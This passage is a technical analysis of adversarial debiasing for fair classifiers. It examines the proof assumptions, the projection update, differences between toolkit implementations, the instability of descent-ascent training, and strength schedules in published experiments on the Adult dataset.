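Propositions 2 and 3 start from an adversary that has failed completely. Proposition 1 is meant to show that training leads there. It assumes that L_A is smooth, convex in the adversary's weights U (bowl-shaped) and concave in the predictor's weights W (dome-shaped). It also requires:

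- weights W₀ with which the predictor gives everyone the same output
- weights U₀ with which the adversary ignores the prediction and does as well as anyone can without it
- convergence of the two models to some W* and U*

The conclusion is that L_A(W*, U*) = L_A(W*, U₀), so the adversary gains nothing from seeing the prediction. The proof compares four losses.

- L_A(W*, U₀) ≥ L_A(W*, U*). The adversary has converged in a bowl, so no other weights do better against W*.
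- L_A(W*, U*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U*). Otherwise the predictor could raise the adversary's loss by moving toward W₀, and the update rule would have pushed it that way.
- L_A(W₀, U*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U₀). Nothing beats U₀ when the output is constant.
- L_A(W₀, U₀) = L_A(W*, U₀). An adversary that ignores the prediction has the same loss against every predictor.

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four losses are equal.

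The proof's comparison between W* and W₀ depends on the projection term. Under the plain penalty, a predictor can stop while the adversary's loss could still rise, because the accuracy gradient cancels the penalty's gradient. In the small model with α = 1, it stops at w₁ = 0.5, where the adversary still beats chance. The projected rule can't stop at such a point, so the proof doesn't apply to code that omits the projection.

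The concavity assumption is a serious problem. Zhang and colleagues concede in a footnote that most uses of neural networks violate the proposition's assumptions, but they argue that proving anything usually requires such assumptions. Concavity fails even for much simpler models. If the predictor's score is a weighted sum of the features and a logistic adversary takes that score as input, the adversary's loss is convex in the score and therefore in W, whereas the proof needs it to be concave. Squared error is also convex, so using it instead doesn't help.

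The proposition assumes convergence, which Zhang and colleagues say is hard to guarantee in theory or in practice. Weights that have stopped moving aren't sufficient evidence of convergence. The implementation in AIF360 cuts the learning rate by 4% at regular intervals, which limits the total distance the weights can travel, so they would eventually settle even if the adversary were still doing better than chance.

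### Testing the projection

The closest published analysis of the projection is by Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*. They compare a "normal" update without the projection to a "modified" update that includes it. Their fairness function, L_F, is meant to be higher when the classifier is fairer.

Celis and Keswani's counterexample for the normal update has the same structure as the worked step above. Most people in one group have the unfavourable label, so accuracy and parity conflict. If the overlap between the gradients is large enough relative to α, each step makes the classifier less fair. (The printed fairness function needs a minus sign for the example to work.) With the projection, the accuracy gradient can't make the classifier less fair. The example shows only that a weak penalty fails, because their inequality no longer holds once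 α is large enough. Their conclusion that the normal update will never ensure fairness in such a case is therefore too strong.

The paper's main theorem covers the modified update with a strength α that decays as t^(−c), where t is the step number and c is below 0.5. L_F comes within ε of its maximum after a number of steps proportional to (1/ε)^(1/(1−2c)). At constant strength (c = 0), halving the remaining distance takes twice as many steps. With c = 0.25 it takes four times as many, and with c = 0.4 it takes 32 times as many. This agrees with the derivation above, in which a weaker α delays fairness but doesn't change the result that training converges to.

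The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the theorem assumes that the lengths of the two gradients stay within a constant factor of each other, so if one is zero, the other must be too. At a perfectly fair classifier there would then be no accuracy to gain by being unfair, which removes the conflict that makes the problem hard. The small model violates the assumption at (0, 1), where only the fairness gradient is zero.

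The theorem may also not describe a contest between the classifier and the adversary. As printed, both are updated to increase L_F. Because L_F includes the negative of the adversary's prediction loss, the classifier's updates partly help the adversary identify the group. Only an added penalty on the difference between the groups' average scores pushes the classifier toward parity.

A companion theorem on the "price of fairness" states a lower bound on how much the method must increase classification loss. The proof doesn't establish this bound, because it derives an upper bound on the excess loss, treats it as an exact value, and then infers the lower bound from that value.

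For an accelerated version of the algorithm, Celis and Keswani prove a weaker upper bound on the fairness shortfall, which includes a term proportional to 1/α that does not shrink with more training. This is still compatible with α affecting only speed, because the true shortfall may be below the bound, and may even be zero.

Their experiments used Adult and synthetic variants of it in which they changed the income labels to strengthen the correlation between income and sex, which is 0.21 in the original data. They measured fairness by the statistical rate, which is the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's, so 1 means parity. The modified update achieved a higher statistical rate than the normal update at every level of correlation. With ordinary gradient descent, the normal update's statistical rate started high but fell quickly as accuracy improved.

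This is evidence that the projection has an effect, but the comparison favours it. In the runs that tracked progress over time, α fell from 0.1 to 0.01 across the 100 steps. A plain penalty that weak should end up close to the untreated model (in the small model, w₁ would be between 0.91 and 0.99). A better test would tune α separately for each rule and then compare accuracy at equal fairness.

Celis and Keswani also varied how fast α decayed, from t^(−0.1) to t^(−1), and found little change in accuracy or statistical rate. This is roughly what the derivation implies for the projected rule, provided training lasts long enough. However, the result is harder to interpret because they also added a penalty on average scores, which acts on the classifier directly.

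*A Tale of Fairness Revisited* (Mashaido and Moh Tangongho, 2021), a student technical report, repeated the comparison on COMPAS. It reports 83.9% accuracy with the normal update and 88.1% with the modified one, and describes the modified result as still fair. This adds very little evidence, because the report shows only one result for each rule, and the modified run used a fairness threshold of 61, apparently a statistical rate of 61%, when the report's own standard was 80%. Memorization is also a concern, since the data had 42,671 columns for 15,201 records.

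### What the software computes

Most people who use adversarial debiasing call a function in a toolkit, and the toolkits don't all compute the same thing.

The printed formula treats all the classifier's weights as one long vector, but AIF360's source code (version 0.2.3) applies the projection separately to each tensor, or array of weights. The default classifier has four tensors: the hidden layer's weights, that layer's biases, the output weights and a single output bias.

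The difference can be large. Suppose two weights are each a tensor of their own, with g_P = (2, 1) and g_A = (1, 1). Removing the projection onto g_A from the whole vector leaves (0.5, −0.5), so accuracy can still improve by changing the two weights in opposite directions. Removing it from each tensor separately leaves (0, 0), because any number is a multiple of any nonzero number. AIF360's output bias is a single-number tensor like these, so as long as its adversary gradient is nonzero, the accuracy loss has no direct influence on it and only −α g_A moves it. The network can still adjust its overall rate of positive predictions through the other weights, but projecting each tensor separately is stricter than the rule in the 2018 paper.

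The optimizer introduces another departure. AIF360 passes the finished bracket to Adam, a popular optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Rescaling the weights separately changes the direction of the step, so it need not respect the projection any more. For instance, let g_P = (3, −1), g_A = (2, 1) and α = 0.1:

| | Direction subtracted from W | Change in L_A |
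|---|---|---|
| Printed rule | (0.8, −2.1) | +0.5η |
| Same bracket, first step of Adam | (1, −1) | −η |

On its first step, Adam keeps little more than the sign of each entry of its input, and here that is enough to turn a step against the adversary into one that helps it. Zhang and colleagues used Adam in all their experiments, so their statement that the predictor never moves in a direction that helps the adversary holds for the formula but not necessarily for their own runs. Projecting after Adam has computed its step is one way to avoid this problem. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) does this in a different setting, training language models on their own judgements.

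Adam also weakens α's effect on the output bias in AIF360. This bias receives only the gradient −α g_A, and Adam's steps barely depend on a gradient's overall scale, so a tenfold change in α hardly alters how fast the bias moves.

AIF360 offers no option to choose a fairness definition. In its source code, the adversary always receives the true labels and is the small one that Zhang and colleagues designed for equalized odds in their 2018 experiment on Adult. The documentation, however, describes an adversary that works from the predictions, which sounds like demographic parity.

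Users can easily miss this. Orange Data Mining, a visual analysis program that uses the AIF360 version, describes the algorithm as focusing on disparate impact and statistical parity, which both compare groups' overall rates of positive predictions. The debiased model in the 2018 paper nearly satisfied equalized odds, but the published counts imply that it predicted a high income for 21.9% of men and 11.8% of women. That gap of 10 percentage points was down from 17 in the untreated model. A user who checked just that gap might conclude that the method had only partly worked.

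The outcome may also differ from what the adversary was designed to achieve. Zhang and colleagues found that their models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds until they increased α during training. AIF360 keeps α constant, so Orange's description could be roughly right on some datasets, though not because of the adversary's inputs.

The printed adversary has no input for y alone, a small flaw that could have a larger effect on the predictor's updates. If everyone's score is 0.5, the adversary can still recover the true label from its inputs, and its loss for the invented lender is 0.647. If all scores approach zero, the label disappears from its inputs, and its loss rises toward 0.693 unless its weights grow fast enough to compensate. Predicting "no" for everyone therefore does better against this adversary than giving everyone 0.5, although both are equally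 fair. When Celis and Keswani ran AIF360's version on their synthetic data, it predicted 0 for everyone on the three datasets where income and sex were most strongly correlated. They don't diagnose the cause, but one would expect this pattern from the missing input.

Fairlearn, another widely used toolkit, lets the user choose between demographic parity (the default) and equalized odds, and gives the adversary the true labels only for equalized odds. Its guide, *Adversarial Mitigation*, includes the 2018 update with its projection term, and the default optimizer is again Adam. AllenNLP's *adversarial_bias_mitigator*, written for language models, also computes the predictor's gradients so that its updates don't help the adversary.

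Gradient reversal code is simpler. The layers below the reversal layer receive g_P − λ g_A, the gradient of the plain penalty. FairLib's *Adversarial Debiasing* works this way despite its name, and its adversary takes an internal representation as input instead of the predictor's output.

| Software | Predictor's update | Adversary's inputs | Definition it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 0.2.3 | Projection, tensor by tensor | Prediction and true label | Equalized odds |
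| Fairlearn, default | Projection | Prediction | Demographic parity |
| Fairlearn, equalized odds option | Projection | Prediction and true label | Equalized odds |
| FairLib | Gradient reversal, no projection | Internal representation | Demographic parity, indirectly |

Two studies can therefore both report results for "adversarial debiasing" at a strength of 1 even though they trained toward different definitions of fairness and used update rules in which that strength has different effects. To compare them, a reader needs to know which toolkit and version each study used and what inputs its adversary received.

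## Why training oscillates, diverges or collapses

The earlier two-weight example paired the predictor with the best possible adversary at every step. In real training, the adversary is still learning, so each predictor update uses an adversary fitted to a slightly older version of the predictor. That delay is enough to make training oscillate, and too large a learning rate makes the oscillations grow.

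### A model with one number on each side

Let w be the strength of the link between predictions and group. At w = 0 the predictions satisfy demographic parity, and a negative w means that they favour the other group. Let u be the adversary's only weight. The losses are

L_P = ½a(w − w₀)²

L_A = ½bu² − uw

The untreated model is at w₀, where L_P is lowest, and a larger a means that moving away from w₀ reduces accuracy more. L_A is the adversary's loss relative to chance. Giving u the same sign as w lowers this loss, while the term ½bu² penalizes overconfident predictions. For a fixed w, the adversary's best weight is u = w/b, which puts its loss w²/(2b) below chance. Its advantage therefore grows with the square of the gap, as in the earlier arithmetic. A logistic adversary's loss has roughly this form when u is small, with b proportional to the variance of the predictor's scores.

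Under the plain penalty, with one learning rate η for both models, a training step is

w ← w − η[a(w − w₀) + αu]

u ← u − η(bu − w)

The second line stops changing u when u = w/b. Putting that into the first line gives the resting point:

w* = ab·w₀ / (ab + α)

As in the two-weight example, more strength brings w* closer to zero, but never all the way.

The next question is whether training reaches the resting point. Each step multiplies the pair's deviation from rest by the matrix

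```
1 − ηa     −ηα
  η       1 − ηb
```

Its eigenvalues, which determine whether repeated multiplication shrinks or enlarges the deviation, are 1 − ηλ, where

λ = ½(a + b) ± ½√((a − b)² − 4α)

When 4α exceeds (a − b)², the number under the root is negative and the eigenvalues are complex. The pair then circles the resting point instead of heading straight for it. If a and b are equal, any positive strength causes rotation. Averaged over a turn, each step multiplies the squared size of the deviation by

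1 − η(a + b) + η²(ab + α)

The middle term shrinks the circle. The last term enlarges it, because a straight step taken along a circle ends slightly outside it. The circles shrink only if

η < (a + b) / (ab + α)

Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, prove the general rule behind this limit. When rotation is much faster than contraction, the largest stable step falls with the square of the ratio of rotation to contraction. In a small generative adversarial network (GAN) they trained, most eigenvalues near the equilibrium were almost purely rotational.

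With a = b = 1 and w₀ = 0.2, the formulas give:

| Strength α | Resting point w* | Learning rate must stay below | Steps to cut the deviation tenfold, at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 7 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 44 |
| 99 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 458 |

Raising α makes the target fairer, but it also speeds up the rotation and narrows the range of stable learning rates. Raising α without changing the learning rate can therefore make a stable run diverge.

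The next table shows how w changes during training at α = 9 for three learning rates. Each run starts from the untreated model with an untrained adversary (w = 0.2, u = 0).

| Step | η = 0.1 (below the limit) | η = 0.2 (at the limit) | η = 0.25 (above the limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.107 | −0.100 | −0.208 |
| 8 | −0.058 | 0.042 | 0.308 |
| 12 | −0.073 | 0.103 | −0.345 |
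| 16 | 0.029 | −0.142 | 0.482 |
| 20 | 0.085 | 0.210 | −0.565 |
| 40 | 0.043 | 0.202 | 1.918 |

Even the stable run crosses parity several times. At step 6 its w is 0.015, closer to zero than the resting point, and at step 10 it is −0.089. The parity gap is an absolute value, so someone who stopped at step 6 would report a very fair model, and someone who stopped at step 10 would report a gap about six times as large. Both differ from the gap at the resting point, which the run was approaching.

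### How much of this comes from the contest

Some of the instability comes from the penalty alone. If the adversary jumped to its best weight before every predictor step, the predictor would be descending a single curve, ½a(w − w₀)² + αw²/(2b), and its learning rate would have to stay below 2b/(ab + α). For a = b = 1, this gives the same limits as before: 1, 0.2 and 0.02. A stronger penalty makes the curve bend more sharply, so the predictor needs smaller steps even without an adversary.

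The delay slows training. At the right learning rate, ordinary gradient descent on that curve reaches the resting point in one step, while adversarial training at α = 9 takes 44 steps just to get ten times closer.

The order of the updates also affects the step-size limit. The steps above compute both gradients before moving either model. If the adversary's gradient is instead computed from the predictor's new weight, the limit for a = b = 1 becomes 2/(1 + √α), which is 1, 0.5 and 0.18 for the three strengths. At α = 99, this is nine times the limit for simultaneous updates. Zhang and Yu (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, prove a similar advantage for alternating updates in several related algorithms. The limit still shrinks as the two models become more tightly coupled. A lemma in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear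 Games* (2025) likewise caps the step size at 1/(2‖A‖), where ‖A‖ measures the strength of the coupling.

The predictor and adversary don't need the same learning rate. At α = 9, the run with both rates at 0.25 diverges, but lowering only the predictor's rate to 0.15 stabilizes it. Zhang and colleagues lowered the predictor's rate faster than they raised α, also to avoid divergence.

Momentum has the opposite effect. Adam steps along a running average of past gradients, with a default weight of 0.9 on the past. Adding only this averaging to the two-number model lowers the limit from 0.2 to about 0.012 at α = 9, and from 0.02 to about 0.001 at α = 99, because old gradients soon point the wrong way as the pair rotates. Adam also rescales each gradient, which this calculation ignores, so these figures are not recommended settings.

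Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) studied a related problem in *Domain Adversarial Training*, using gradient reversal to transfer a classifier from one set of handwritten digits to another. As one would expect, plain gradient descent was the most stable of the standard optimizers, followed by momentum and then Adam, which diverged at learning rates above 0.001.

They also proved that gradient reversal needs a cap on the learning rate when rotation is strong. In their worked example, the coupling between the shared layers and the domain classifier is 99. (Their formula gives a cap of about 0.0006 there. The 0.0062 printed in the paper is ten times too high.)

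One fairness result seems to contradict this. Celis and Keswani found that an accelerated version of the projected update, which uses a form of momentum, reached good accuracy and fairness sooner than the ordinary version. But they also added a penalty on average scores, so less of the pressure on the classifier came from an adversary.

### The same model with the projection term

With only one number w, the accuracy gradient lies entirely along the adversary's gradient, so the projection removes all of it. The predictor's step becomes

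w ← w − ηαu

With projection, the target is w = 0, rotation begins when 4α exceeds b², and the learning rate must stay below b/α. For b = 1 the limits are 1, 0.11 and 0.01, and the last two are about half what they were without projection. Accuracy had helped damp the swings by pulling w toward a fixed value, but projection removes that pull. At α = 9, cutting the deviation tenfold takes about 160 steps at the best learning rate, compared with 44 without projection.

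In the model, this limit on the predictor's learning rate doesn't depend on the adversary's rate, as long as the adversary's rate stays below 2/b. All the damping comes from b, which is proportional to the variance of the predictor's scores and so shrinks as the predictor approaches a constant output. Other things being equal, a projected run therefore becomes harder to stabilize as it nears collapse.

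### What two numbers leave out

In a predictor with many weights, the projection removes only part of the accuracy gradient, so actual training should fall between the two versions of the model. The curvatures a and b also change during training, and nobody knows them in advance, so the formulas show which way the limits move but don't give a learning rate for a particular dataset.

Training on small batches adds gradient noise that keeps pushing the predictor and adversary away from equilibrium, so a run can keep oscillating without diverging. At α = 9, the same noise produces a mean squared deviation 19 times as large at a learning rate of η = 0.19 as at η = 0.1, although both rates are stable.

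Finally, w can grow without limit in the model, whereas real predictions are probabilities between 0 and 1. A predictor that overshoots badly produces scores very close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. Its slope is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.001 at 0.999. Large errors may then produce very small gradients, and a run that began by diverging may get stuck.

### What theory says about descent-ascent in general

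If b is zero, the projected version becomes a bilinear game, in which each side's loss is linear in its own number, and no learning rate is stable. Zhang and Yu prove that simultaneous gradient descent-ascent always diverges on such games and that alternating updates can cycle but don't converge.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same behaviour in a GAN with one parameter on each side. The discriminator's slope grows as the generator approaches the real data and is steepest when the generator reaches it, so it pushes the generator past. In the two-number model's run at η = 0.1, u likewise peaks at step 5, just before w reaches parity, at more than three times its resting value. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) shows that a newer GAN loss has the same flaw unless the training adds regularization.

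Neural networks make the problem worse. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies games in which each side's weights pass through a nonlinear function, such as a sigmoid, before entering a bilinear objective. With infinitely small steps, the weights can repeatedly return close to their starting values. They can also get stuck where a nonlinear function is flat, at a point unrelated to the min-max solution. Finite steps also make the weights drift outward. Flokas and colleagues conclude that reaching the intended solution, when it happens, depends more on a lucky starting point than on the adversarial design.

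Training can converge stably and still fail. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) prove in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* that gradient descent-ascent can settle at points that are not even local min-max solutions.

The two-number model can do this if b is negative, which is impossible for a logistic adversary but possible for one with a hidden layer. With the plain penalty and a = 2, b = −0.5, α = 2 and w₀ = 0.2, training converges to w = −0.2 and u = 0.4 for small learning rates. The bias is as large as it was at the start, with the groups swapped. With w fixed, the adversary's loss is higher at this value of u than at any nearby value. Training stays there because whenever u drifts, w shifts in response and drives u back. Someone who looked only at the flat loss curves would think the run had worked.

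*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) shows that gradient training can also settle at points that are not equilibria in a wider class of games. It also shows that when the players' losses are not exact opposites, gradient training almost never reaches some of the equilibria.

Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, examines how much faster the adversary should learn than the predictor when the adversary's loss may have a complicated shape but has no false minima. The adversary's learning rate must exceed the predictor's by a factor on the order of κ², where κ is the ratio of the largest curvature in the problem to a lower bound on how strongly the adversary's loss pulls it toward its best response. For κ = 10, that factor is roughly 100, up to a constant.

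If the ratio is much smaller, training can orbit forever, even with exact gradients. This happens in Ha's example even though the predictor's objective against a perfect adversary is a simple bowl. A much larger ratio slows the predictor, and noise from the adversary's gradients leaves errors in the predictor that take a long time to fade. These are worst cases. In the two-number model, slowing the adversary never causes divergence by itself.

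Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) give the other result in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*. They consider a game in which each player picks three numbers between 0 and 1. The points where neither player can gain from a small move form a closed loop of six edges plus one isolated point. The paper proves that no continuous, deterministic learning rule can both leave all of these points fixed and reliably converge to the set from every starting position. The proof covers gradient descent-ascent and versions of it with momentum.

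This has limited practical importance for debiasing, because training on random batches is not deterministic and an engineer needs only one good solution, not the whole set. But it does rule out one natural kind of general-purpose fix.

Some modified optimizers do have convergence guarantees. *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (Ruiz, Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a rate for one of them on smooth problems that are convex in one player's parameters and concave in the other's. Even when the classifier and adversary are both logistic models, debiasing meets that condition at best when α is small.

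### Failures that fairness researchers have seen

*Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti, 2021), a paper on fair representations, describes stochastic gradient descent-ascent as "often unstable and unreliable in practice". That description covers several problems that need different remedies.

**Divergence.** The weights keep growing, and the losses swing more and more widely or become invalid numbers. Zhang and colleagues warn that badly chosen settings make their algorithm diverge quickly. Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* lists too high a learning rate as a possible cause of diverging parameters. By the formula above, a large α alone can make the rate too high. If a run with the same α and a much lower rate settles, the step size was probably the problem.

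When training **collapses**, the predictor gives nearly everyone the same answer. Fairlearn's developers saw this on their example dataset, where the predictor and the adversary got stuck favouring one class. They call it mode collapse, a term borrowed from GANs, where it usually means that the generator produces only a few kinds of image. AIF360 also collapsed in Celis and Keswani's runs, predicting 0 for everyone on some synthetic datasets.

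If the predictor gives the same output for every input, no adversary can infer the protected attribute from that output, and both losses may then lack a gradient to move the predictor away from it. In the logs, the adversary's loss is at chance and the parity gap is close to zero, which looks like success. Accuracy reveals the collapse because it equals the share of the most common label. On the Adult test set that Zhang and colleagues used, predicting a low income for everyone is 76.4% accurate, while their debiased model reached 84.5%.

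**Local minima.** Training can settle at a point where accuracy is reasonable but the model is still unfair by the chosen definition. Zhang and colleagues blamed local minima for a drift toward demographic parity, which they countered by raising α. The term is slightly loose because the two models don't minimize a shared loss. The false resting points of Daskalakis and Panageas are a better description of what can happen, although nobody has shown that the 2018 runs ended at one. A typical sign would be steady loss curves but different final fairness gaps across random seeds.

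**A lagging adversary** can have a loss at chance even though group information remains, because it hasn't kept up with the predictor. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary fits this pattern, since it missed information that a newly trained probe recovered. Training the adversary further against a frozen predictor tests for lag directly. If its loss then falls well below chance on new data, it was lagging.

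Elazar and Goldberg's experiment doesn't show that the lag produced a cycle like Ha's. That part remains an inference from theory.

### Failures with weaker evidence

The two-number model predicts **oscillation** for almost any useful strength, and GAN researchers have documented it well. For fairness training, the evidence is mostly indirect. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports a parity gap of 16.3 ± 7.5 points on Adult and suggests that adversarial objectives are harder to optimize. That spread could come from runs stopping at different points in an oscillation or from runs settling in different places. FFB, a fairness benchmark, shows unstable fairness curves during training. This is closer to direct evidence, but batch noise can also make a curve jump without any rotation.

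A more specific sign is an adversary that does worse than chance. In the run at η = 0.1, the adversary's loss rises above chance at step 6 and stays there for several steps. By then w is near zero or negative, but u still reflects the old bias, so the adversary makes confident predictions from a pattern that has disappeared or reversed. A loss at chance is less informative because it could result from either a fair predictor or a lagging adversary that had learned nothing. Repeated rises above chance that coincide with changes in which group the model favours would be good evidence of rotation. Detecting those changes requires logging the signed gap, because the absolute gap hides every reversal.

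Ha's analysis suggests that an adversary that learns too fast passes its own batch noise on to the predictor. The fairness gap would then jump from batch to batch and become more stable when the adversary's learning rate falls or the batches get larger.

A very accurate adversary can also stop being useful. The gradient of its loss with respect to its logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability it assigns to the true group. At p = 0.99 the gradient is only 0.01, so the predictor gets almost no information about how to hide the group. Fairlearn lists diminishing gradients among the general hazards of adversarial learning, but doesn't report them on its dataset. The problem is more plausible for an adversary whose input is a hidden layer, where group information can be nearly complete, than for one whose input is a single output score.

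Fairlearn recommends training slowly, keeping the two losses balanced and tracking validation accuracy. Slow training helps prevent divergence, and tracking accuracy helps detect collapse. Balanced losses are harder to interpret, because an adversary may perform at chance for three reasons: the predictor has learned to hide the protected attribute, the adversary has fallen behind the predictor in training, or the predictor gives the same output for every input.

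## Choosing the strength of the adversary

Zhang and colleagues got good results on the Adult census data only after tuning how the adversary's strength and the learning rate changed during training.

### The 2018 experiment on Adult

Zhang and colleagues used a logistic regression to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and they aimed for equalized odds between men and women. They trained it once with the small adversary described earlier and once without it, then tested both versions on 16,281 people.

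| | Women, untreated | Women, debiased | Men, untreated | Men, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The gap in false positive rates shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap in false negative rates from 8.3 to 1.1. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

The paper's confusion tables give the counts behind these rates. The next table shows how many people in each group the two models predicted to be high earners.

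| Group in the test set | People | Untreated | Debiased | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women earning over $50,000 | 590 | 325 | 327 | +2 |
| Women earning $50,000 or less | 4,831 | 120 | 313 | +193 |
| Men earning over $50,000 | 3,256 | 2,062 | 1,840 | −222 |
| Men earning $50,000 or less | 7,604 | 697 | 533 | −164 |

Debiasing barely helped high-earning women. Men's and women's false negative rates moved closer because the debiased model missed 222 more high-earning men, and their false positive rates moved closer mainly because it wrongly predicted a high income for 193 more women. In total, it made 249 more errors than the untreated model, 191 of them about women, who make up only a third of the test set.

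A prediction of high income also became much less reliable for women. It was right 73% of the time before debiasing and 51% afterward, while for men it rose from 75% to 78%. Equalized odds permits this because it sets no condition on how often a positive prediction is correct.

Neither of the remaining gaps is statistically significant (p = 0.25 for false positives and 0.62 for false negatives), but this is weak evidence that the error rates are equal. With only 590 high-earning women in the test set, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in false negative rates runs from about −3 to +5 percentage points. The test also does not account for variation between training runs, and the paper reports only one run of each model.

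Zhang and colleagues compare their result with the earlier adversarial model of Beutel and colleagues, whose false positive rates after debiasing were 3.1% for women and 17.8% for men. Zhang's 2018 model came much closer to equal rates, though Beutel's had lower false negative rates (8.2% and 15.2%). The comparison is loose because Beutel's team was aiming for equality of opportunity.

### A strength that grows and a strength that falls

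To counter the drift toward demographic parity, Zhang and colleagues set α = √t, where t is the training step, so α is 10 at step 100 and 100 at step 10,000. They also made the predictor's learning rate proportional to 1/t. The product of α and the learning rate then shrinks as 1/√t, which helps because a stronger adversary requires smaller steps.

The effect is to put accuracy first and fairness later. Suppose that the gradients keep a constant length and the optimizer is plain gradient descent. Over 10,000 steps, the predictor then makes half of its total movement toward accuracy in the first 75 steps or so, but takes about 2,500 steps to make half of its movement against the adversary. (Adam, which Zhang and colleagues used, largely ignores the overall length of the gradient, so there α mostly changes the direction of each step.)

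The paper gives no numbers for the untuned runs or for other schedules, so it is hard to judge how much this schedule matters. Zhang and colleagues admit that the training is "hard to get right and often touchy".

Celis and Keswani used the same projected update, but their α falls over time as 1/√t. At step 10,000 it is 0.01, while Zhang's is 100. Celis and Keswani write their update with a constant learning rate, so the push against the adversary at each step shrinks as 1/√t, as it does in Zhang's 2018 schedule. The methods differ in the push toward accuracy, which fades in Zhang's schedule and stays at full strength in theirs.

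A run that ends with accuracy dominant may drift away from fairness. To guard against this, Celis and Keswani have the user pick a minimum statistical rate, such as 0.8. During training, the program records the most accurate model that meets this minimum on the training data, and it returns that model at the end. The user therefore controls fairness more through the threshold than through α. However, a model chosen as the best of many noisy checkpoints will tend to look better on the training data than on new data. Celis and Keswani's convergence theorem also covers only strengths that fall more slowly than 1/√t, which narrowly excludes the schedule they recommend.

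Gradient reversal usually comes with a schedule tied to the length of the run. *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (2026) uses the standard formula,

λ(p) = λ_max · (2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1)

where p is the fraction of training completed. The strength starts at zero, reaches 46% of its maximum a tenth of the way through and 99% at the halfway point. Doubling the number of steps leaves the final strength unchanged, whereas under α = √t it raises the final strength by 41%.

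### Defaults and search ranges

AIF360 sets the strength to 0.1 by default and keeps it constant while the learning rate decays exponentially. In its version for the Python library scikit-learn, setting the strength to None selects the 2018 schedule instead. None is easy to misread as turning the adversary off, but a separate option does that.

If 80% of Adult is training data, the default batch size of 128 and 50 passes through the data give about 15,000 steps. By the end of training, √t is about 120, or 1,200 times the default of 0.1.

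Lale, a library that automates the choice of models and settings, wraps the AIF360 version. Its default strength is also 0.1, but its search covers strengths from 0.03125 to 32,768, a factor of about a million. The search samples on a logarithmic scale, so three quarters of random draws are above 1 and about one in twelve is below the default. It can also vary the batch size from 4 to 512 and the number of passes from 5 to 500. On Adult, these ranges allow from about 380 to nearly 5 million training steps.

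A range this wide suggests that nobody knew in advance which values would work well. A wider search helps only if candidates are scored on fairness as well as accuracy, because scoring on accuracy alone would tend to select a weak adversary.

### Fairlearn's worked example

Fairlearn's user guide shows two models trained on Adult for demographic parity, one without tuning and one with it. An example page in a newer version of the documentation repeats the tuned run with a different result. In all the runs, "selection" apparently means a prediction of $50,000 or less, because the code treats the first label in the dataset as the positive one. The true rates below come from the 2018 test set.

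| | Women selected | Men selected | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 89.1% | 70.0% | 19.1 points | |
| Untuned run | 97.9% | 48.5% | 49.4 points | 78% |
| Tuned run, older documentation | 74.3% | 87.1% | 12.7 points | 80.1% |
| Tuned run, newer documentation | 93.2% | 89.8% | 3.3 points | 80.6% |

The untuned run selected 98% of women and 48% of men, a gap more than twice as wide as the one in the data. Its accuracy, which the guide calls quite good, was 90% for women and 72% for men, only about one or two points higher than a model would score by predicting a low income for everyone (about 89% and 70%). Zhang's logistic regression without debiasing was more accurate and had a smaller gap, of 17 points, so in this case adversarial training with default settings was worse than no debiasing.

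For the tuned run, Fairlearn adapts the 2018 schedule. It sets α = 0.3√t and starts Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, which it multiplies by 0.995 after every step. Every 50 steps, the code checks the model and stops training if the parity gap is below 3 points, accuracy is above 80%, and the selection rate is between 1% and 99%. The limits on the selection rate prevent training from stopping on a model that has collapsed to predicting the same class for almost everyone.

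The newer page prints three checkpoints before the final test:

| | Parity gap | Accuracy | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 0.03 points | 61.5% | 59.9% |
| Second checkpoint | 0.00 points | 79.6% | 5.2% |
| Third checkpoint | 0.35 points | 80.9% | 9.0% |
| Final test | 3.34 points | 80.6% | 90.9% |

The third checkpoint met all the conditions, so training stopped around step 150, roughly halfway through the first of ten planned passes through the data. At that point α was about 3.7.

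The selection rate jumps from 9.0% at the checkpoints to 90.9% in the final test, presumably because the checkpoints count high-income predictions and the final test counts low-income ones. Swapping the labels can't change the absolute gap, but the gap is almost ten times as large in the final test. The checkpoints use training data and the final test uses new people, but sampling noise on a test set of this size would explain only about 1 point. The two calculations probably differ in some other way, and the stopping rule may have been checking the wrong gap.

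The older version's stopping rule uses the test set, so the final figures aren't an independent test. Even with that advantage, the final gap of 12.7 points doesn't meet the rule, which means no checkpoint met it and training ran for all ten passes. The learning rate had fallen below 1% of its starting value by step 1,000, so the remaining 2,000 or so steps barely changed the model.

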